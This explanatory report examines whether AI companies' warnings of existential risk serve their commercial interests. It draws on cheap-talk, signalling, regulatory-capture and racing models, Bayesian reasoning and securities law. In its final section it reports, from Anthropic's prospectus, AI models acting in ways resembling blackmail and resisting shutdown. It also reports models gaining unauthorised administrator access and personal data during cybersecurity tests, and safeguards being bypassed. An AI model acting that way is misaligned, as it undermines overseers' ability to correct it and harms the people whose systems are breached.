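# Commercial Incentives of AI Companies and Their Warnings of Existential Risk

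## The dispute over company warnings and company money

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems warn the public that AI could kill everyone or permanently escape human control. They also raise very large sums from investors and compete hard for customers. Some critics conclude that the warnings help sales. Others think money leads the companies to say too little about the danger and to resist rules against it. The dispute is several years old, and it intensified in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, prepared to sell shares to the public.

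On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on the social platform X. He warned that the people developing AI "earnestly believe" it may wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and said this was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 percent, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for the whole industry to slow down. In October Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company gives the US securities regulator before selling shares, and listed "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the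 things that could go wrong, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Five days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the strongest internal models could safely go on sale.

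Commentators disagree about whether the events of those eleven weeks were good or bad for business. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report on the resignation published in Fortune, noted that sceptics see talk of a threat to humanity as part of a push to make the products seem all-powerful. But the investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought Coxon's warning could stop the share sale altogether, according to Duprey's *Chamath Palihapitiya* (2026).

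### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. A frontier AI company is a firm that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, or Google (through Google DeepMind). Much of what these companies' leaders warn about is less severe than existential risk. Amodei's September essay covers loss of control, but also cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. His most concrete near-term fear is that a swarm of AI agents takes over the internet and does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The world could recover from such a disaster.

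A conflict of interest is a situation in which a person's money, job or status could bias a judgement that others rely on, whether or not it does. Coxon, for example, told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have become his to keep, and so had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Critics of the companies have interests too, since some invest in rival firms or have written books about AI hype. A conflict of interest is a reason to look for other evidence, but it does not make a statement false.

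Hype is promotion that makes a technology look more powerful or more urgent than the evidence warrants. Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, said on the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED that much of the AI sales pitch relies on a fear of being left behind. Hanna's examples were the manager whose competitors will pull ahead, the teacher who fails to prepare her students, and the worker still doing things the old way.

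### Where the money comes from

A company training a frontier model pays for chips, electricity and researchers long before any customer pays for the result. A young company covers the gap by selling shares to venture capital firms in private funding rounds, each of which sets a price for the whole company. These investors profit only if someone later pays more for the shares, so the price depends heavily on beliefs about what the technology will become.

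Large technology firms also invest in AI companies, and often supply them too. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. All three also rent out the computers on which AI models run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of the company's non-voting shares as primarily "strategic business partners". Google DeepMind does not need outside investors, since Google can fund it from advertising and cloud income.

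Customers pay by subscription or by use. Companies depend more on this money each year because they now commit to spending far in advance. Mills noted in her account of the filing that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment leases, while its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. The last source of money is public shareholders. Once a company lists, anyone can buy shares, and founders, staff and early investors have a market in which to sell theirs.

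Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and the founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other questions. These arrangements reduce outside shareholders' control of the company, but the founders and employees still have their own interest in a high share price.

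### The fear before the companies

Writers worried about machines escaping human control long before anyone sold AI. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines, and added that it would have to be docile enough to stay under control. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, the year the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument that AI could cause human extinction to a wide readership. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites former staff who said the seven left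 mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly, though some also mentioned a personal conflict between Altman and Amodei. The heads of all three companies signed the Statement on AI Risk in May 2023. Anthropic became a public company in November 2026.

This order of events rules out the crudest suspicion, that companies invented the fear to sell products. Companies may still repeat it more often or more loudly because it benefits them. In 2015, Altman had no chatbot to sell, but he would soon need donors and recruits.

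Most later versions of the dispute start from the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023. It is a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did hundreds of academics, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists. The sentence contains no estimate of probability and no demand for any particular law, and signing it did not commit a company to anything.

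### Four claims about motive

*The hype claim* is that companies warn of extinction because it makes their products look powerful to buyers and investors. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, gives the best recent version of it in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He argues that companies with record valuations must appear to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the species. Buyers will infer that a system able to wipe out civilization can also handle office email. Serazio does not accuse anyone of lying. He writes that the risks can be real and that the doomsday talk is part of the sale "intentional or not".

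That concession makes his argument harder to refute but also less damning. If the warnings help sales whatever the speaker believes, then proof that a speaker is sincere does not refute it, and only evidence about how buyers and investors react could. Many critics make the stronger claim that companies choose to warn because it helps sales. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, leans toward that claim in remarks to the BBC, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), where she calls the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

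*The distraction claim* is that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes. Bender makes this charge too, citing environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. Soon after the 2023 Statement, the law professor Ryan Calo argued in Undark, a science magazine, that addressing biased systems, surveillance or lost jobs takes company money and staff. He expected mitigating extinction to require only some vague white papers, a few workshops and donations to friendly laboratories. Calo thought most of the signatories were sincere, but that the market still rewarded their choice of subject. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had already argued that societies can manage several risks at once. Calo replied that money and attention are finite, and that the Statement itself used the word "priority".

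Calo's estimate of the cost is out of date. By November 2026, Amodei was proposing laws that would place outside evaluators inside companies and limit the speed of AI development (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Whatever his motives, these laws would cost companies more than workshops if passed.

Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the historical case that the warnings are a distraction in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. Cigarette makers met in New York in 1953 and agreed to ask for more research into harms that scientists had already found. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives use a new tactic, pointing to a larger, later danger. He notes that a US government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. He contrasts these with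 a September 2023 speech in which the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the Statement's wording and praised voluntary rules, and he notes that she later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. He thinks it unlikely that executives had a secret plan, and that they probably just saw that the story worked.

Kayser-Bril's dates show that officials changed their vocabulary in 2023, but not that companies caused the change. Hinton and Bengio were giving the same warnings, and ChatGPT had been released only months before. Kayser-Bril also relies on the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in AI development, which Elon Musk signed and then ignored. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic never signed it, and Amodei still writes that a pause "made little sense back then". Kayser-Bril observes that even the nuclear industry always minimised its dangers, but this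 could also support the opposite view, since AI companies' break with precedent may be a clever tactic or a sign that they are frightened.

*The capture claim* is that companies use extinction warnings to obtain rules that favour them over rivals. Regulatory capture means that a regulator or a rule comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt startups. Audits, reports and compliance staff cost roughly the same for a small firm as for a large one, so a rule that barely affects a large firm can keep a newcomer out. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, applied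 the same suspicion to Amodei's call for a slower frontier, saying that the word "frontier" "functions like a moat".

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks repeated the accusation in August, after leaving his post. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, so his side of the dispute raises conflict-of-interest concerns too.

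Sacks and Kayser-Bril often appear as allies against the same companies, but they disagree about what the warnings did. Kayser-Bril argues that the warnings helped produce weak, voluntary rules, while Sacks argues that they produced too many binding ones. Both could be right, Kayser-Bril about the European Union and Sacks about American states, but a critic cannot make both claims about the same law.

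*The downplaying claim*, which runs against the other three, is that commercial interest leads companies to understate danger or resist rules against it. Coxon holds a version of it. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of caring more about beating each other than about safety. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would have to "cut corners". Employees who spoke to Mills in November feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought their bosses were out of touch with how severe the risks had become. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026) complained of understatement in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*.

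Much of the support for the claim comes from companies that do not warn at all. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips train most of the models, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. If talk of extinction were good for business, both men would have had a commercial reason to warn of it. Altman's record is mixed. His 2024 essay on the coming "intelligence age" did not mention extinction, but in the autumn of 2026 he was promoting his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development.

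Amodei accepts part of the charge, writing that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. He describes Anthropic's answer as a "race to the top", in which safe practices attract customers and recruits, so rivals have to copy them. Amodei, who has much to gain from being believed, says the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and has pressed its warnings even when this brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture.

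### What each claim predicts

Nobody can observe a motive directly, but the four claims imply different outcomes that anyone can check. For example, a company's share price should hold or rise after it issues a warning if warnings work as advertising, and fall if commercial interest favours silence. Other tests distinguish the claims less well. A company that already follows the rules it asks for might be trying to burden its rivals, or might simply believe what it says. The answers may also differ between companies, since Anthropic and Meta have said nearly opposite things in public. A warning can also be true even if it benefits the company that issues it.

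| Evidence | Hype claim | Distraction claim | Capture claim | Downplaying claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor filings | Extinction is prominent in publicity, faint where the law punishes false statements | Much on future catastrophe, little on present harms | New rules look like an advantage over rivals | Internal papers are grimmer than public statements |
| Share prices | Hold or rise after a warning | Fall on action against present harms, not on extinction warnings | Large firms gain and small rivals lose when strict rules advance | Fall after a warning |
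| Lobbying | Loud warnings, little work for binding rules | Support for rules on future risks, opposition to rules on present harms | Support for rules that small firms can least afford | Opposition to binding safety rules |
| Conduct | Warnings cluster around launches and fundraising; no costly restraint | Safety money goes to distant risks | The company already does what it wants the law to require of others | Safety promises weaken when a rival pulls ahead |
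| Views of outsiders | Less worried than the companies | More worried about present harms than about extinction | Want rules that bind the largest firms harder | At least as worried as the companies |

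## When a company gains by warning about its own product

Each of the four claims makes an assumption about what a warning does for the company that issues it. The hype claim assumes that the warning impresses buyers, and the capture claim assumes that it leads to rules that hurt rivals. Economists have modeled both effects, mostly for other industries. Their models help to work out when a self-interested company would warn and when its audience would have reason to believe the warning.

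### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk is a statement that has no direct consequences for the speaker, who can therefore make it whether or not it is true. Signing the 2023 Statement on AI Risk was cheap talk, but the signatures could still have carried information. Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain in *Cheap Talk* that listeners act on what they hear, and a speaker who shares some of the listener's interests is worse off when the listener acts on a falsehood.

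Their example is a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. If a hard job would overwhelm a low-ability Sally and an easy one would bore a high-ability Sally, she will tell the employer the truth, and the employer can believe her. If the hard job pays better and nobody can easily monitor her work, she will claim high ability either way, so the employer learns nothing from her claim. According to the hype claim, AI companies are in this second position because they want the public to think their models are powerful regardless of what the models can do.

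In many real cases, the speaker wants to exaggerate, but only somewhat. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes this situation. Suppose the danger from AI runs from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely as far as the public knows, and a company wants the public to believe the danger is 0.1 higher than it is. Precise statements cannot stay credible, because a company that knows the level is 0.5 will announce 0.6, the public will learn to subtract 0.1, the company will then announce 0.7, and so on.

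Vaguer statements can still be credible. Suppose the company says only "low" or "high", and the public takes "low" to mean a danger of up to 0.3 (0.15 on average) and "high" to mean anything above that (0.65 on average). A company that knows the danger is 0.2 wants the public to believe it is 0.3. Saying "high" would raise the public's estimate to 0.65, which is much further from 0.3 than 0.15 is, so the company honestly says "low". The dividing line is 0.3 because a company that knows the danger is 0.3 wants the public to believe it is 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65.

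In *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) derives the general rule for this version of the model. If *b* is the amount by which the speaker wants to inflate belief, successive dividing lines between messages satisfy θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4*b*. With two messages, the line is at ½ − 2*b*. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the line is at zero and the company's words carry no information.

If the company instead wants the danger to look 0.1 smaller than it is, the line moves to 0.7, and "high" means 0.85 on average. The word "high" is therefore stronger evidence of danger when the company had a reason not to say it. How strong it is depends heavily on whether the company gains by exaggerating the danger or by downplaying it, which is what the hype claim and the downplaying claim disagree about.

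A company may have commercial reasons both to exaggerate and to understate the power of its technology, because powerful technology attracts investors and worries regulators. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) showed that a second audience can either make a speaker more honest or spoil communication with the first. A company that wants to exaggerate to investors and understate to regulators cannot do both in one public statement, so the truth may be its best choice. But a company that would speak frankly to safety researchers in private may say nothing useful in public because regulators are listening too.

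Speakers can also change their message to suit the audience. When Sam Altman addressed Congress in 2023, he listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity but left out the threat to humanity's existence that he had blogged about in 2015, according to *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders* from If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book on extinction risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The omission would be odd if he were using fear of extinction to obtain favourable laws. But he signed the Statement that same year, so the episode is weak evidence either way.

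### Acts that cost something

A costly signal is an action expensive enough that someone who did not believe the message would be unlikely to take it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) introduced the idea, using education as the signal. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart. Each unit of schooling costs the less productive workers 1, in money and effort, and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would be left with 0.5 after getting the schooling, compared with 1 without it, and so does not get it. A more productive worker would be left with 1.25, and so does. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups. If schooling cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn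 nothing from it.

A costly signal is informative only if it costs the insincere more than the sincere. For example, a company might lose $2 billion in sales by delaying a new model but gain $1 billion from a reputation for care. A chief executive who thinks the danger is imaginary would not delay, because the company would lose $1 billion overall. One who fears the danger, and would pay $1.5 billion to reduce it, would come out $0.5 billion ahead by delaying. The delay would therefore reveal something about the executive's beliefs. If the reputation were worth $3 billion, both executives would delay, and an observer could infer nothing about what they believed.

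The more profitable caution becomes in Dario Amodei's "race to the top", the less a company's caution reveals about what its leaders believe, although the caution may protect people just as well.

Spence was writing about people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. AI companies speak publicly all the time and could lose such a reputation. But that risk gives them a stronger reason to be honest in revenue forecasts than in warnings of extinction, because everyone can check a forecast once its date arrives.

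### Rules that hurt rivals more

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because the state can do things for them that they cannot do themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. A few firms share the gains, so each has a strong reason to lobby. The costs are spread across millions of customers, each of whom loses too little to fight back.

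Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) describes how a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs, if the measure also raises its rivals' costs enough that the market price rises by more than the firm's average cost does. For example, an audit costing $50 million a year adds 0.1 percent to the costs of a company that spends $50 billion, and 10 percent to those of a company that spends $500 million. A rule that exempts small firms raises only the larger firms' costs.

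The best-known analogy for this comes from Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In the American South, Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought it wrong. Bootleggers liked the same laws because closing the legal shops for a day sent them customers. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to act. In 2023 Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI startups, applied the phrase to AI, with the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers.

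Yandle's coalition needs both bootleggers and Baptists, so finding someone who profits from a rule doesn't rule out sincere moral support for it, though critics sometimes use the phrase as if it did. The bootleggers' profit also doesn't settle whether the shops should close on Sunday. In AI, one person can play both roles, since a chief executive may fear the technology and own shares in a company that strict rules would favour.

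### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, the chief executive of a company worth $100 billion warns that AI could end humanity. Buyers and investors conclude that the company's models must be very capable, which adds 4 percent, or $4 billion, to its value. The warning also raises the chance of a strict safety rule by 10 percentage points. The rule would cost the company 30 percent of its value, or $30 billion, so the expected loss is $3 billion. But the rule would also force out weaker rivals, and taking over their business would add 15 percent to the company's value, for an expected gain of $1.5 billion. Together, these effects give the company an expected net gain of 4 − 3 + 1.5 = $2.5 billion from the warning.

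If the effect on demand is 1 percent instead of 4, the same company loses $0.5 billion, and it breaks even at 1.5 percent. The actual size of the effect cannot be determined from theory.

The rule costs this company $30 billion and returns $15 billion. So the company should warn loudly and then lobby against the rule, as the hype claim predicts. The capture claim would hold only if the business taken from rivals were worth more than $30 billion.

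Ten points is also a high estimate for one speaker's effect. If hundreds of academics already give the same warning, one more might add only one point, which would raise the gain to $3.85 billion. If every company reasoned this way, their combined warnings could bring about a rule that leaves them all poorer. However, a warning about AI in general also advertises competitors' models, which reduces the 4 percent.

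### Racing despite the danger

A company may also believe its own warnings and still keep building. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how that happens. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

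Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and all choose the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But with probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and in that case it has only added ε to the chance of disaster. Gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ/(*en*) is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. Safety falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises with a larger μ, which means that skill counts for more relative to cutting corners.

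The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ set at 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Information raises the risk of disaster because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to take risks. Nobody in the model lies, and every team knows the odds and gains nothing from a disaster. With five hostile teams, a disaster still happens at least 80% of the time. The model supports the downplaying claim's account of competition, in which pressure from rivals leads people who take the risk seriously to cut corners anyway.

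Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons for this haste. Each company wants the commercial prize for arriving first, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates for all of them. In Gan's main example, three companies race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common speed limit set to maximise the companies' own joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 4.1 percent. If one company slows down alone, its rivals also slow down, but only partly.

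Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the rivalry so that the companies would race at that pace, so the figures are illustrations, not estimates. But the companies still prefer the speed limit even though the benchmark leaves out customers and the public. A company could ask for rules that bind everybody because it is frightened or because it wants to protect its future profits, without planning to crush small competitors.

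*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives some reason to doubt the sincerity of a company that calls the hazard very high but keeps racing. It models two profit-seeking firms that watch each other and can speed up or pause at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. The firms race when the hazard is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the leader pauses to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

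But Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their latest models from each other. In Gan's model, companies race at a 75 percent risk because each chooses a single level of research effort for the whole period and cannot reward a rival for slowing down. Racing is some evidence that a company's warnings are insincere, but it is weak evidence when companies cannot see or respond to each other's restraint.

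### Bad publicity in place of rules

Fear of bad publicity might partly substitute for regulation. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) simulates companies that choose between safe products, which cost extra to make, and unsafe ones. Users decide whether to adopt the products, and can either pay for a careful news outlet, which identifies a company's choice correctly with probability *q*, or follow a free one that guesses.

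If every user followed the careful outlet, and the outlet were right with probability *q*, a safe company would win a share *q* of its possible customers and an unsafe one 1 − *q*. The safe company would then earn more as long as the extra cost of safety stayed below (2*q* − 1) times the value of a customer. With a customer worth 0.4, that limit is 0.32 when the outlet is right nine times in ten and 0.08 when it is right six times in ten.

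In the simulations, where users differed from one another, safety broke down when reporting was unreliable, when careful reporting or safe products cost too much, or when too few companies and users behaved well at the start. Of more than a million starting points, 38.6 percent led to companies making only unsafe products and users refusing all of them. In other cases, safety rose and fell repeatedly. Once most products were safe, users stopped paying for careful news, and unsafe companies returned. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk, helped fund the work.

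The simulation covers only harm to the user, which is an important limitation when the risk is extinction. After Google's AI search feature suggested putting glue on pizza in May 2024, people mocked it online and Google improved it. A customer whose AI system works well has no comparable reason to drop it, even if its maker's research endangers everyone. A company may therefore lose fewer sales by warning of extinction than by admitting that its chatbot gives bad medical advice. This gives the distraction claim a plausible mechanism that doesn't require companies to conspire.

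### What a motive reveals about truth

A roofer who reports a leak will profit if the owner believes him, but the leak may still be real. Judging a claim true or false by its source is the genetic fallacy. If Anyone Builds It raises this objection to the claim that warnings about AI are hype. It argues that the danger is equally real whether or not talking about it is profitable, so people should examine the technology rather than the executives. The people behind the site were giving the warning before the companies existed, though they do have a book to sell.

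The objection is logically correct, but most people cannot check the danger for themselves. They have to rely on testimony, and a speaker's motive affects how strong that testimony is as evidence. Bayes' rule quantifies the effect. The listener multiplies their initial odds that the danger is real by the chance that this speaker would warn if it were real, divided by the chance that the same speaker would warn if it were not.

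In this example, all the probabilities are invented. A listener initially believes there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is real, which means it is real in 20 of 100 possible worlds and absent in 80. A disinterested expert warns with probability 0.8 when the danger is real and 0.2 when it is absent, so the expert warns in 16 of the 20 worlds and 16 of the 80. After hearing this warning, the listener should believe there is a 50 percent chance that the danger is real. A speaker who profits from warning does so in 18 of the 20 worlds and 48 of the 80, so the listener's estimate should rise only to 27 percent. A speaker who loses by warning does so in 6 of the 20 worlds and 2.4 of the 80, so the estimate should rise to 71 percent.

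| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% | 6% |
| Profits from warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| Loses by warning | 0.3 | 0.03 | 71% | 15% |

At most, a sales motive makes a warning worthless as evidence. If a speaker would warn whether or not there was danger, the warning leaves the listener's belief at 20 percent, where it started. It would lower that belief only if the speaker were more likely to warn when there was no danger, and a sales motive alone does not have that effect. Critics who conclude that a warning is false because the speaker profits from it have therefore discounted it too much.

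If warnings are good for business, as the hype claim holds, then companies that decline to warn are passing up money, and their silence should reassure a listener as much as a neutral expert's would. Dismissals of the risk by Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang would then deserve a good deal of weight, though they would barely matter if warnings are bad for business.

A listener also should not count warnings from several interested parties as separate pieces of evidence. Ten independent speakers of the second kind would raise the listener's belief from 20 to about 94 percent. But ten company chiefs who share a motive are far from independent, and their combined warnings may be little stronger as evidence than a single warning.

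### Testing the distraction argument

The distraction claim is about how warnings affect public attention, so it could be correct even if every warning were sincere and true. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the claim as a formal argument, drawing on articles and interviews. The first premise is that talk about existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debate while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from harms AI causes today. The distraction claim follows if both premises are true.

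Swoboda and colleagues doubt nearly all of the argument that AI companies gain by warning of existential risk. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the funding and the worry. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, but usually by playing down risks, as the tobacco and energy companies did. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, drew attention to a present harm when he publicly called biased output from the company's image generator unacceptable. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

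Their reconstruction is easier to attack than the view most critics hold. It combines four effects in one premise, although a critic needs only one of them to make the case. Their best evidence on attention is that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased. That rules out a collapse of interest, but interest might have grown faster without competition from talk of extinction, and only experiments can settle whether it would have. The legislative examples stop in 2024.

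Swoboda and colleagues have a stronger case against the second premise, which treats attention as a fixed quantity. A frightening new subject can bring in people and funds that would otherwise have gone to something unrelated to AI, even though money and attention are finite, as Ryan Calo objected. They concede that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. They call the claim largely unsupported, which is fair but falls short of refuting it. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, though this matters less because they don't ask readers to take their word for it.

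They also argue that using extinction as a distraction would be risky because it would make lawmakers and the public more worried about AI and bring more regulation now. Other defenders of the companies' sincerity argue that no sensible marketing department would choose to say its industry might kill everyone. They reason that if people really believed this, they would shut the industry down, and would make far greater sacrifices to do so than they would to protect translators' jobs or remove bias from image generators.

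The reply works only if people believe the warning. Many critics find the idea of extinction so outlandish that they take the warning as boasting, and they assume lawmakers do too. If they are right, a warning could impress buyers without leading anyone to close a laboratory. The invented company's $2.5 billion gain disappears if the warning adds just 2.5 percentage points to the chance of a shutdown that would wipe out its whole value. If the warning adds half a point, the company still gains $2 billion. Warning is most profitable while people half believe it, so a company that warned only for profit should warn less as lawmakers begin to take the danger seriously.

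## What investor filings and internal documents say

Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger issued their warnings on social media in September 2026, where exaggerating or leaving something out carried little legal risk. A company selling shares to the public faces more. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, noted that month that Anthropic would soon have to put its view of the risks into a document that its officers and directors sign and large banks underwrite. Until then, the site wrote, existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing" for the company to discuss.

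### Warnings under securities law

The US Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy shares in a public offering sue if the prospectus contains a false statement about something important, or leaves out a fact that buyers needed. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Directors, signing officers and the underwriting banks can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. In 1995 Congress gave companies some protection for forecasts, but not for forecasts made in initial public offerings.

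Lawyers list every risk they can in investor filings, because omitting a danger that later materialises can ruin a company, while listing one that never does causes almost no harm. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports and found that the share mentioning AI risks rose from 4 percent in 2020 to 43 percent in 2024, though many of the passages were generic.

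The mere presence of an extinction warning in Anthropic's prospectus is thus weak evidence that its managers believe it. The length of the risk factors section is not much stronger evidence. Mills reported that it runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. But the same section runs to 50,400 words for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that poses no obvious extinction risk.

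Wording is more informative, especially when it changes. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) found that US companies mostly repeat their previous reports, and that companies that rewrite them tend to have worse share returns afterwards. Wording can also matter in court. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' data, but its parent company, Alphabet, kept describing such failures to investors as something that could happen. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that investors could sue over this, because warning that a risk is hypothetical may mislead them once it has come true. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

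### Extinction in Anthropic's prospectus

Before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) discussed how Anthropic's lawyers might word the possible end of civilisation as a risk factor, and included its own draft. The filing's actual wording, quoted in full in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), begins "Concerns have been raised". Anthropic attributes these concerns to people inside the company and to outside researchers, regulators, policymakers and others in the industry. The concern is that "sufficiently advanced" systems "could" pose catastrophic or existential risks without appropriate safeguards, particularly if people misuse them, turn them into weapons or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

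Hubinger had put it differently in September: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He also gave odds, as did Dario Amodei. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. An investor who read only the sentence in the prospectus would not learn that Amodei, the chief executive, shares the concern, or how likely he thinks the outcome is.

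Anthropic is much blunter about what has already happened. It tells investors that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. It also says that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got around them. AI models, including Anthropic's own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down. Four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident Mills described, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic added that it found no evidence of these models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

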